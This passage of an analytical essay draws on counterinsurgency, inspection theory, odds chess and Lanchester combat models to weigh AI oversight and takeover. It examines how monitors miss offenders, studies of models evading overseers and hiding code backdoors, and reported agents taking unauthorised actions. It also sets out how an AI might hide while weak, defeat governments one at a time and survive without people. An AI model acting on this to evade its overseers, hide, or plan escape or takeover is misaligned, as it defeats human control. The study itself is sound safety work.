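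Van Wie concludes that how an army uses its forces matters more than what kind of forces it has. The Ramadi case still supports much of Lyall and Wilson's explanation, because the brigade began to catch the remaining insurgents with local help after its soldiers got out of their vehicles. An army that was superior in battle could still learn about a city, but its superiority did not give it that knowledge.

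### Rare offenders and false alarms

An overseer of AI agents may be able to examine every one of them, which no army could do with a population. But when offenders are rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent agents. If 10 of 10,000 agents misbehave, a detector that catches 95% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 100 innocent agents and 9 or 10 offenders.

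- It correctly flags 9.5 of the 10 offenders on average.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless agents, or about 100.
- Of roughly 109 alarms, 9.5 are right, which is under 9%.

Catching every offender would raise the share of flagged agents that are offenders to only 9.1%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half of the flagged agents to be offenders, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless agent in a thousand.

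A second check can reduce false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it were as accurate as the first, it would leave about nine offenders and one harmless agent flagged, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be right. But if both checks rely on the same misleading account of the agent's work, they may well make the same mistakes, and the second would add little.

False accusations are common in wars and often fatal. The historian Peter Hart, whose work Kalyvas cites, found that most of the people the IRA punished as informers between 1916 and 1923 had never informed. Peru's special courts for terrorism convicted hundreds of people who turned out to be innocent, and by mid-2000 the country had released 1,089. In one Colombian town, the authorities arrested 74 people on the word of one man.

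Such mistakes can strengthen opponents and make them harder to find. Dell and Querubin, in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, studied an algorithm that the United States used to target air strikes in Vietnam. Because the algorithm rounded its scores, they could compare places that were nearly alike but received different amounts of bombing. They found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. In Iraq, according to *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Coalition forces received fewer tips after government forces accidentally killed civilians, and more after insurgents killed them.

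But Kalyvas also found that punishment can deter even when it often hits the wrong people. The IRA's campaign against informers worked, although British intelligence thought that nearly all the victims had never informed. Neighbours could not know who had informed, and they tended to assume the IRA had its reasons. Deterrence fails when the mistakes are obvious, because people then conclude that obedience will not keep them safe. If there is another side, they may turn to it for protection.

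Needlessly shutting down an AI agent does much less harm than wrongly killing a person, but the harm adds up. If the overseer in the example shut down every flagged agent, it would lose the work of about 100 harmless ones. This would be worthwhile only if each offender did more than about ten times as much damage as a harmless agent was worth. That is clearly true of agents that might sabotage a power grid, but probably not of agents that pad their reports. Staff may also stop taking alarms seriously if nine in ten are false.

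An overseer can also pause an agent while someone checks it, then let it continue if the alarm was false. A wrongly paused agent has no relatives who will join the other side in response. False alarms are therefore far more tolerable for an overseer than for an army, provided that the overseer has enough reviewers and the work can wait.

### What it takes to deter a violation

An overseer would not need to catch many offenders if the risk of detection deterred violations. Inspection theory, a branch of game theory, shows how high that risk has to be. If an agent gains g from an undetected violation, loses L if caught, and is caught with probability p, its average gain from a violation is (1 − p)g − pL. This is negative when p exceeds g/(g + L). Kalyvas applies the same condition to villagers tempted to help the other side.

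| Gain if undetected | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | Above 10% |
| 10 | 10 | Above 50% |
| 10 | 1 | Above 91% |
| 10 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

A more capable inspector can raise p, the probability of detecting a violation, but not above 100%. When the agent has almost nothing to lose, even an inspector that catches nine violations in ten fails to deter it. Kalyvas makes the same point about people, arguing that where one side has total control, only martyrs work for the other.

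The value of p also depends on how much the inspector looks at. If it recognises every violation it sees but reads only one record in twenty, p is 5%, and greater skill cannot raise it.

The inspector also has incentives. Suppose an inspection costs 1 and always finds any violation, and catching a violation saves the inspector 50. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is above 2%. If agents violate less often than that, the inspector saves money by not inspecting, which makes violations attractive again. The violation rate therefore settles at 2%.

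In this model, a harsher penalty does not lower the violation rate, because the inspector can deter agents with fewer inspections and so carries out fewer. Cheaper inspections do lower it, because they make it worthwhile to look for rarer violations. An inspector that could commit to a fixed inspection rate just above g/(g + L) would do better still, but it would have to keep paying for inspections that found almost nothing.

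It is hard to say how much an AI agent stands to lose if it is caught (L). Deletion may matter little to a copy that will stop running when its task ends anyway. Retraining could matter more if a model cares how its later versions behave, but nobody knows whether current models care about this. Deterrence also doesn't work on an agent that has convinced itself that its action is allowed, as some models did in the replays of the UK AI Security Institute's July incident. An overseer can stop such agents only by catching them in time or by denying them access to what they might damage.

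### A watcher that reads everything

In Kalyvas's account, governments need informers because direct surveillance takes a large administration, which they seldom have in contested areas. AI could change this because software can continuously read every message and bank record it has access to, at little cost per person. Judging by the inspection model, this would matter a great deal, since it makes inspections cheaper and raises the share of records examined.

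Even without AI, much stronger sides have sometimes found hidden opponents without willing civilian informers. Kalyvas reviews three studies that depart from his original theory in this way. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, paramilitaries targeted individuals even in districts that guerrillas largely controlled, because guerrilla defectors gave them names. Israel used selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled, which the researchers attribute to its far greater power and to the split between Fatah and Hamas. In Vietnam, the government obtained intelligence from contested and partly rebel-held areas, probably in part because civilians feared collective punishment if they kept quiet.

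Kalyvas accepts that an actor with overwhelming resources can get useful information this way, which is evidence that superiority helps with identifying opponents. But the information still comes from defectors and frightened civilians who decide to tell what they know. These cases show that a strong side has more ways to make people talk, but they don't show that it can do without them. Better information also may not be enough, since the South Vietnamese government lost the war.

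Automated surveillance has gone furthest in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. Leaked government documents show that in one week of June 2017 a data-analysis platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which China calls training centres, and detained another 706 as criminals. Nobody outside the government can say how many had done anything violent. The state did not need to know either, because it was willing to lock up thousands of harmless people, who had no rival authority to turn to. Besides software, the state also relied on a dense network of police stations and checkpoints, and on hundreds of thousands of officials who visited people at home.

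Records of AI agents can be far more complete than records of people. A company that runs an agent on its own computers can store every instruction the agent receives and every command it issues. When Anthropic looked for break-ins by its models in 2026, such records let Claude review millions of transcripts, far more than people could have read. But the company's earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four serious incidents because it left out the relevant transcripts, so even a better reviewer would not have found it.

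Even with a complete log of the agent's commands, a reviewer may misjudge whether the agent had permission, especially if its written reasoning makes the action look justified. The four incidents are those Claude recognised as serious, and nobody has a separate count of any it might have missed.

An agent's actions are harder to trace once it leaves its operator's computers. The people who run a website often can't tell which model sent a request or on whose behalf. When an agent works through a person's account, the site's records may show only that person. To trace an action to an agent, the people running the site would have to match their records with those of the company that ran the agent, and that company may be in another country or have kept no records.

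### People hiding from an AI

How well hiding would protect people from a hostile AI depends on what the AI had to find. A few saboteurs with hand tools are hard to pick out in a city, but a project to build a rival AI is much easier to spot because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity. An AI whose only goal was to prevent such projects could leave most hidden opponents alone.

An AI that needed people to run its power stations would have a harder task, because it would have to tell sabotage from ordinary mistakes. If it punished too many innocent workers, the rest would have less reason to obey. It would also need informers willing to report their colleagues, and it would have to protect those informers. It could protect them best where it already had cameras and machines, so, like Kalyvas's armies, it would need some control to gain more, though its surveillance would take far fewer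 resources.

Indiscriminate punishment backfires mainly because people can join the other side. If an AI had already defeated every government, nobody could protect them, and punishing the wrong people would harm the AI less than it harmed the United States in Vietnam.

While people still held power, an AI plotting against them would be the weaker side and would have to hide. People would then have to identify it among billions of ordinary computer processes. This evidence therefore gives the domination assumption some support for the early stages of a conflict, when hiding would help the AI. For the later stages, it counts against the idea that an AI could easily govern people, but hardly at all against the idea that it could remove them.

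### Agents hiding from an overseer

The oversight assumption is more plausible for agents that run on the overseer's own computers than the record of guerrilla wars suggests. The overseer is like an army in a village it fully controls. It can record everything and pause any agent it suspects, and an agent that reports another has little reason to fear retaliation. A more capable overseer should also raise fewer false alarms, the area with the most room for improvement in the base-rate example.

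Reliable oversight requires more than capability. An overseer also needs access to the right records and must keep paying for checks that rarely find anything. Where one violation could be disastrous, a detector that misses 5% of offenders is not good enough, and the threat of deletion may not deter enough violations to compensate.

With agents from many developers, the overseer is more like an army in a contested district. It sees what the agents do on its own site but little of their instructions or reasoning, and it can't retrain them. It may do better to hold their owners responsible. A company that would lose a deposit or face a lawsuit has a large L even if its agent has none, so a moderate chance of detection could be enough to make the company supervise its agent. This works only if the marketplace can identify which company owns the agent.

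## How much skill can offset a material handicap

Chess is a good place to measure how much material a more skilful side can give up and still win, because both players see every piece and neither can survive by hiding, as guerrillas do. In a game at odds, the stronger player starts without certain pieces. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points.

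### An amateur against Stockfish

Comparing humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. The blogger titotal dropped that assumption in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. A casual player with an estimated rating of about 1100, titotal played the engine Stockfish 14, which is rated about 3549. With equal material, the Elo scale gives the amateur roughly a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning.

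| Pieces Stockfish started without | The human's extra material | Games the human won |
|---|---|---|
| Rook | 14% | About 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | About 50% |
| Queen | 30% | About 90% |

These are small samples. The queen-odds figure comes from ten games, and titotal describes only four at two-bishop odds. At rook odds, titotal took about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. At knight odds, titotal lost every time.

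The winning method was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30. If both sides then lose all their knights and bishops, the human has 27 against 18, so the advantage grows from 30% to 50%. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less than its point value suggests, because rooks start in the corners and usually matter late in the game. By then, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

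Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argued that it is pointless to work out the details of a fight with a far superior AI, because the weaker side can't expect to win. By the same reasoning, the chess engine Stockfish should beat an amateur even when it plays without its queen. It doesn't, and titotal concludes that a large enough imbalance of resources will defeat any level of intelligence. A less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might then beat a more intelligent one that has turned against them.

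As titotal accepts, the experiment can't show how large the imbalance would have to be. Real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, and titotal expects all of these to favour the more intelligent side. But an AI caught early might face all the world's armies while still relying on people for electricity.

Some readers objected that a superintelligence would stay hidden while it was weak. This is a serious difference from chess, where players agree on the handicap before the first move. An AI that could choose when to start a conflict would partly choose its own handicap. Another reader pointed out that in strategy games, the computer often gets extra resources at higher difficulty levels and human players still beat it reliably.

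### Engines trained to play from behind

Stockfish looks for the best move against a perfect opponent. When it is a queen down, every move loses to such an opponent, so its calculations are a poor guide to which move a person would find hardest to answer. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero has since trained a version of its engine, Leela, specifically to play at odds.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two fast matches in which Leela started each game without a knight against grandmasters with almost identical ratings. In March 2024, David Navara played a version that used an ordinary network, winning six games, drawing two and losing two. In December, Awonder Liang played a version with a specialised network, winning one game, drawing seven and losing six. The difference between the two results is equivalent to about 280 Elo points, though two short matches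 give only a rough measure.

| Human side | Leela's handicap | Time limit | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, before the special training | Knight | Fast | 30% |
| Awonder Liang, after it | Knight | Fast | 68% |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 88% |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | 68% |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | Slow | 71% |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | Blitz | 41% |

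Nakamura, one of the world's best players, also drew a match at queen odds in bullet, which is faster than blitz. Kaufman (2025) writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the extra rook to help him much more than the extra knight did. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the odds versions of Leela on his home computers and chooses their settings, so he is reporting on his own project. Anyone can replay most of the games online, though.

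The Jerusalem event on 29 November 2025 is the best evidence so far, because the players had plenty of time, met in person and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once on one home computer. In the 31 games it started without a rook, against players with an average rating of 2166, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old and may have been stronger than their ratings. For decades, people had assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any engine in a slow game.

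The website that hosted the games gives each player an accuracy score based on how good their moves were. Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela at rook odds with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92%. Players had to play almost perfectly to win from a position that should have been easy.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could win more points than Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela started each game without its queen and its opponent without a knight, a net handicap of about 6 points of material. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave the players one more second per move. Several grandmasters and nine international masters, who hold the title just below grandmaster, still failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating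 over 2700, came out ahead, winning 20–14 overall after a losing first day. The next best score was 25–32. Leela used a network trained for rook odds because nobody had trained one for this handicap.

### How Leela wins

An opponent who made no serious mistakes would beat Leela at any of the larger handicaps, so Leela has to provoke mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds chess, finding the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension. The engine often has to accept an even worse position, for example by giving up another pawn or two, to get a chance of winning.

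Leela also avoids even exchanges, which stops its opponents from using titotal's method. Kaufman explains that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. He thinks this works against other engines too, so Leela's success does not depend only on human psychology. In the queen-for-knight games, Leela often aimed for blocked positions in which the human could not make progress without giving some material back. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, which gave the human many chances to make a mistake.

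Titotal's results underestimate how much skill can offset a material disadvantage. An amateur rated 1100 beat Stockfish nine times in ten when the engine started without its queen, but the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a human now needs to be close to international master strength to score half the points against Leela at the same odds in blitz. The blitz time limit may explain part of this difference.

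### How the exchange rate varies

Leela Chess Zero's results and estimates suggest the following break-even points, meaning the rating at which a human would score about 50% against Leela.

| Leela's handicap | Time limit | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Slow | About 2600 |
| Rook | Slow | About 2400 |
| Two knights | Slow | About 2000 |
| Rook | Blitz | About 2900 |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz | About 2600 |
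| Queen | Blitz | About 2400 |

The two-knight figure is the least certain, because it comes from only five games, three of them against children of 12 or 13.

If Leela with all its pieces is about as strong as today's Stockfish, at roughly 3700, starting a slow game without a rook lowers its strength by about 1,300 rating points, to the level of an international master. Starting without two knights lowers it by about 1,700 points, to the level of a good club player. Even a far superior player therefore loses to ordinary opponents if the handicap is large enough.

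At rook odds, human players do about 600 rating points better in slow games than in blitz. The usual gap is about 500, so extra time seems to help even more when the human starts ahead. This matters for AI because a system that thinks and acts much faster than people could force them to decide in a hurry. If people noticed the threat early and could stop to think, the slow games would be the better guide.

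A handicap also matters more between strong players than between weak ones. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, about 600 when the weaker player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Beginners lose pieces so often that one more hardly matters. Humans' greater resources would likewise help little if governments didn't know how to use them against an AI.

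These numbers are very noisy. In the forum discussion *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objects that blitz results prove nothing because players overlook things so easily at that speed. Kaufman replies that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. But he says strong players seldom agree to long games for small prizes, and cheating is harder to detect in long games. He adds that people lose partly through blunders and partly because Leela gradually outplays them, and that at full queen odds they usually have to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

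A few people can also account for a large share of the online games. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman reports that after an upgrade in late January, Leela had lost only two of nearly 1,500 blitz games at knight odds. Around the same time, one strong player played 169 fast games without winning any. Rating scales also differ. Leela's performance in the queen-for-knight challenge rated 2582 on the International Chess Federation's blitz scale but 3036 on Chess.com's. The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems, but it had only 31 games at rook odds.

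### What chess leaves out

Chess has fixed rules and no secrets, allies or growing armies, so a critic could reasonably say that we can learn nothing about war from how much skill it takes to make up for missing pieces.

Each of these differences could help either side. Without fixed rules, an AI could invent a weapon, but people could also switch off its computers. Both sides could hide their plans and look for allies. An AI that could copy itself and earn money might reduce a large initial handicap before any fighting began, which no chess engine can do. I expect these differences to favour the AI as long as people do not know they are in a conflict, and to favour people more once they do.

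Odds chess also differs from an attack on people in how much the AI can practice. By December 2025 Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games online, and after the loss to Navara its developers could train a new network and try again. An AI that attacked people and failed might not get a second attempt. It could rehearse in simulations, but only against its own guesses about how people would react. People would be unprepared too, and practice helps them. Xiong said his earlier games against Leela at full queen odds had been very useful.

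The organisers also banned computer assistance, because a player with an extra rook and an engine's advice would win easily. Nobody could enforce such a ban in a real conflict, so people with AI systems they could trust would be in a much better position than the players in Jerusalem. This supports titotal's suggestion about a weaker but cooperative AI, though the suggestion fails if those systems help the attacker instead.

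Leela lost about one in six of its rook-odds games in Jerusalem, and losing had no consequences for it. An AI that expected people to delete it after a failed attack might find the same risk unacceptable and wait until it was more likely to win. The results also have almost no bearing on whether a superior AI could make people obey, because a chess player who delivers checkmate needs nothing further from the loser.

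### Games between overseers and agents

Engels, Baek and colleagues used a similar method to study oversight in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had more than a dozen language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop the other, the Houdini, from evading oversight.

- **Mafia:** five villagers, who are the Guards, discuss and vote on which player is secretly the Mafia member.
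- **Debate:** two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard decides which answer is right.
- **Backdoor Code:** the Houdini hides a flaw in a working program, and the Guard judges whether the program contains one.
- **Wargames:** the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the system monitoring it. A third model narrates and decides after five rounds whether the AI escaped.

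The researchers measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then gave each model two more ratings in every game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is the Guard's rating in that game and H is the Houdini's. Plotting these ratings against general ability shows how much each side gains from being more capable.

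| Game | As the overseer becomes more capable | As the agent becomes more capable | Estimated oversight success against an agent 400 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improves, faster than the agent does | Improves | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improves | Hardly changes | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hardly changes | Improves a lot | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improves | Hardly changes | 9.4% |

The last column covers overseers weaker than the agent. It assumes the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a shorter summary of the work, adds that success generally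 falls to almost zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points.

These percentages are extrapolations that assume the trends continue in a straight line. The models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no overseer faced an agent 400 points ahead of it.

### When the overseer is the stronger player

The models played both roles, so the overseer was the more capable side in many of the games. But in their theoretical analysis, Engels and colleagues consider only agents stronger than the first overseer. They write that oversight is otherwise unnecessary, because a trusted Guard stronger than the agent already exists. This comes close to taking the oversight assumption for granted, and their own curves are reason to doubt it.

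More capable overseers did better in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but extra capability barely helped them in Backdoor Code. Results also varied within Debate, where judges with more general ability did better on three sets of questions but hardly any better on a fourth.

Suppose an overseer and an agent are evenly matched in a game when their general ability is equal, and the overseer then gains 400 points of general ability. If each of those points adds one point to its rating in the game, the overseer wins 91% of the time. If each adds only a quarter of a point, the overseer wins 64% of the time and would need a 1,600-point lead in general ability to reach 91%.

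Winning reliably takes an even larger lead. By the same formula, an overseer needs a lead of about 800 points in the game itself to win 99% of the time and about 1,200 to win 99.9%, with each further tenfold cut in failures taking another 400 points. An overseer that wins 99.9% of the time would still miss about 1,000 of every million attempts to evade it.

More capability can also stop helping altogether. In one counting game, players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models above a certain level find the perfect strategy, and after that being smarter makes no difference. An overseer could reach a similar limit if the records it sees don't contain what it needs to know.

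The Backdoor Code results look less alarming when broken down, because more capable Houdinis did better mainly by writing more hidden flaws that worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working flaw when a more capable model had written it. Even the strongest Houdinis did not do much better than 50% against the weakest Guards. But the flaws were simple and would often have been obvious to people, whereas a real attack might be spread across many files.

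In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) ran a related test, not a replication, on nine AI monitors. Xu found no clear link between the monitors' general capability and how far they fell short of the best possible result, but a sample this small could reveal only a large effect.

All of the models that Engels and colleagues tested are now far behind the best ones, and they misbehaved because the researchers told them to. In Wargames, the winner depended on what the narrator found plausible. The study also provides little evidence about overseers who are outnumbered. Mafia has five overseers and one opponent, while a company might have a few overseers and thousands of agents. However, a developer could retrain the agent, which the overseer in Mafia, Debate or Backdoor Code cannot do.

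Engels and colleagues also consider an overseer that faces the same test repeatedly and loses control for good if it fails once. If the overseer has a 1% chance of failing each test and the tests are independent, its chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 tests. With monthly tests, that would take less than six years.

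## Numbers, supplies and time

Chess pieces need no fuel, and neither player can make more of them during a game. In a real conflict, a weak side may survive because it has more people, because the strong side can't keep its forces supplied, or because it can wait. These advantages might not work against an AI, which can copy itself and may become more capable while it waits. But the AI still runs on machines that people maintain.

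### Lanchester's two laws

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how two forces wear each other down. R and G are the sizes of the forces, and a and b measure how effective each unit of R and G, respectively, is at hitting the other side.

Under the square law, which applies when both sides can see their targets, two forces are evenly matched when aR² = bG², where R and G are the numbers of units on each side and a and b are their respective effectiveness per unit. A larger force fires more shots and also makes the enemy divide its fire among more targets. A force outnumbered ten to one therefore needs 100 times the effectiveness per unit to fight to a draw.

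If both sides fire blindly into an area, the condition for an even fight is aR = bG, the linear law. A larger force fires more shots but is also easier to hit, so a force outnumbered ten to one needs only ten times the effectiveness per unit to match it.

Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 500 equally good ones until one side is gone. The larger force has 866 survivors under the square law and 500 under the linear law. Splitting a force also weakens it under the square law. If 1,000 soldiers fight two groups of 500 one after the other, they destroy both and have 707 left, whereas under the linear law nobody survives on either side. Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, prove a more general version of this. Under the square law, a force gets the best ratio of enemy losses to its own by sending everyone to one battlefield, while under the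 linear law the number it sends to a battlefield doesn't change the ratio there.

People are divided among nearly 200 countries, so an AI whose copies worked together could gain an advantage by fighting governments one at a time. The advantage would be smaller if the AI's opponents were hard to see.

### Fighting people who hide

Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, combined the two laws. Regular soldiers, R, stand in the open, while guerrillas, G, hide and take aim. The regulars can only fire blindly at the area where the guerrillas are. The forces are evenly matched when

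(a/2)R² = bG.

Here b is the number of regulars each guerrilla hits per day, and a is the fraction of surviving guerrillas each regular hits per day. As the fight goes on, each regular hits fewer guerrillas per day because fewer are left to hit.

Suppose 1,000 guerrillas each hit one regular every 100 days, so b is 0.01. Each regular hits 0.002% of the surviving guerrillas a day, so a is 0.00002. At the start, each regular hits one guerrilla every 50 days, but when 100 guerrillas remain, he hits only one every 500 days. The formula gives an even fight at 1,000 regulars, even though each regular starts out twice as effective as a guerrilla. If the regulars could see their targets and kept up their initial rate, 707 would be enough for an even fight.

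Better hiding raises the number of regulars needed much further. If it cut their rate of hits to a hundredth, they would need 10,000 soldiers against the same 1,000 guerrillas. Recruiting more guerrillas raises the requirement as much as improving concealment by the same factor. With four times as many guerrillas in the original area, or a quarter of the hit rate, the regulars would need 2,000 soldiers. The increase from recruiting is smaller than in an open battle, where four times as many opponents would require four times as many regulars, because blind fire hits more people in a crowded area. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011) uses a similar model and concludes that even a large attacker would struggle to suppress a small force scattered through a population.

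In Deitchman's model, an AI hunting hidden people with a tenth of the soldiers it would otherwise need would have to make each soldier 100 times as effective. Better cameras and image analysis could provide some of that increase. But the model favours whichever side hides, and early in a conflict that would probably be the AI.

### How well the laws fit real battles

A 1954 analysis of the battle of Iwo Jima supported the square law, and Stymfal (2022) writes that analysts have since widely used it as the default for large modern battles. Most later tests have not supported it. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on historical land battles. None could establish the square law, and they gave little support to the linear law either. However, seven of the nine used only the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, so the tests cover little of military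 history. Lanchester did not think his equations should apply to ground combat.

*Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) found that neither law fitted that campaign. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) compared many versions of the equations with daily records. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well or consistently better than the others. With the right values for a and b, any of them would give about the same result.

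Guerrilla wars are even harder to predict, because they often end when one side gives up rather than when it runs out of soldiers. *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements* acknowledges that its equations cannot predict an insurgency's outcome.

The models are therefore no basis for calculating how many robots could defeat an army, but they are more useful for explaining why the value of numbers depends on visibility and coordination. Research on animals also suggests that coordination matters. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews studies of fights between groups and finds that the larger group usually wins. Vervet monkeys are an exception. Their larger groups spread out more, and spread-out groups were less likely to win.

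### Copies with the same goals and the same flaws

About eight billion people are alive, but few are soldiers, and they would have to agree on whom to fight. Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies would work at computers, and a copy adds to an AI's fighting strength only if it controls something that can do damage, such as a drone or a hacked power station.

The number of working copies also depends on hardware, because a copy can't do anything without a chip to run on. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a country's power to depend on both the capability of its AI systems and the number of chips available to run them.

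If copies of an AI have the same goals, they avoid many of the disputes that divide human allies. A copy in one country could also predict fairly well what a copy in another would do, even if the two could not communicate. This would help the AI attack in many places at once.

But copies of a model can act differently even though their training was identical. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, agents running Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of 43 runs. Copies receive different instructions and see different things, and small differences early in a task can lead to very different actions later. So some copies might report a conspiracy that others had joined.

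Copies can also share a weakness. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, because they all ran the same software. If people found an input that reliably confused one copy of a hostile AI, it would probably confuse many others. People differ far more from one another, so a trick that fools one person may fail on the next, though their differences also make it harder for them to act together.

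When agents run on the same model, an overseer that finds a flaw in one can use it against the others, because they probably share it. But if the overseer's monitors are also copies of one model, they probably share flaws too. If each monitor misses 10% of violations, two monitors with unrelated weaknesses would both miss only 1%, but two copies with the same blind spot would still miss 10%. A thousand copies could read more records than one, but they might all overlook the same kind of misconduct.

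### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Some developers publish them, so anyone with suitable computers can download the model, run as many copies as the hardware allows and retrain it. The developer cannot recall those copies or switch them off. It can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone use it.

The best of these open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives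 a longer lag for cybersecurity work in *Open-weight models*.

| What was compared | Date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, broad index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, same index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Average lag since January, broad index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |

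The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Developers may have tuned open-weight models to the public questions. If so, the longer figure better reflects how the models do on unfamiliar work. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

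A model half a year behind can still do a lot of harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which led the open-weight models in cybersecurity, could exploit the gap between the publication of a security fix and its delivery to users. It turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

An overseer can do little about agents running on such models except block them from its own site. Its one advantage is that it can download the same model and test it as often as it likes. But the results may mislead it if the agents' owners have retrained the model to remove its safeguards.

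### Chips, electricity and people to maintain them

Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people currently provide. Some participants in online forum discussions about AI takeover argue that this dependence is one of humanity's best protections. They think an AI would find it easier to kill people than to automate enough of the economy to survive without them. If people disappeared tomorrow, power grids would begin to fail within days, and the machines that could repair them would soon lose power too.

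One participant replies with a thought experiment in which everyone has died. A single AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, runs on one chip and has a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and build more robots from scrap. Each working chip can run another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips perhaps decades, so the AI has a long time to work out how to make new ones. It could use simple manufacturing methods that would be far too slow for a business with competitors.

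The reply depends on the AI being able to run on a single chip. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, far more than most houses have. But Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of the best models within a year. If that continues, a dangerous AI that needs a data centre when it first appears could run on a home computer a year later.

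A similar forum debate is about sending the Germany of 1939 back to the Europe of 1910. One participant thinks its tanks would soon run out of fuel because the economy of 1910 could not supply enough. Another thinks Germany would first conquer western Europe and use the industry there or, failing that, reorganise its own economy within a year or two and then go on to conquer. An AI with advanced weapons might also run short of supplies if it destroyed or lost the factories that made them. An AI that could run on ordinary computers would be better placed, like the nineteenth-century armies that fed themselves from the land they crossed.

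### Attacking the machines

If AI depends on a few large sites, opponents can attack those sites. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can sabotage a rival's AI project relatively easily, using methods that range from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They expect this to deter states from trying to dominate the world with AI, because rivals would disable the project first. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

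"Superintelligence Strategy" describes states that watch each other's AI projects and act before one succeeds. It also compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors in Mexico. An AI project could thus be easy to stop in one year and almost impossible to stop a few years later. The threat to stop a project works only if rivals notice it in time and are willing to risk a war over it.

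Once an AI had spread to computers around the world, destroying a few buildings would no longer be enough. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, examines three ways to respond to a dangerous AI that is already widely distributed:

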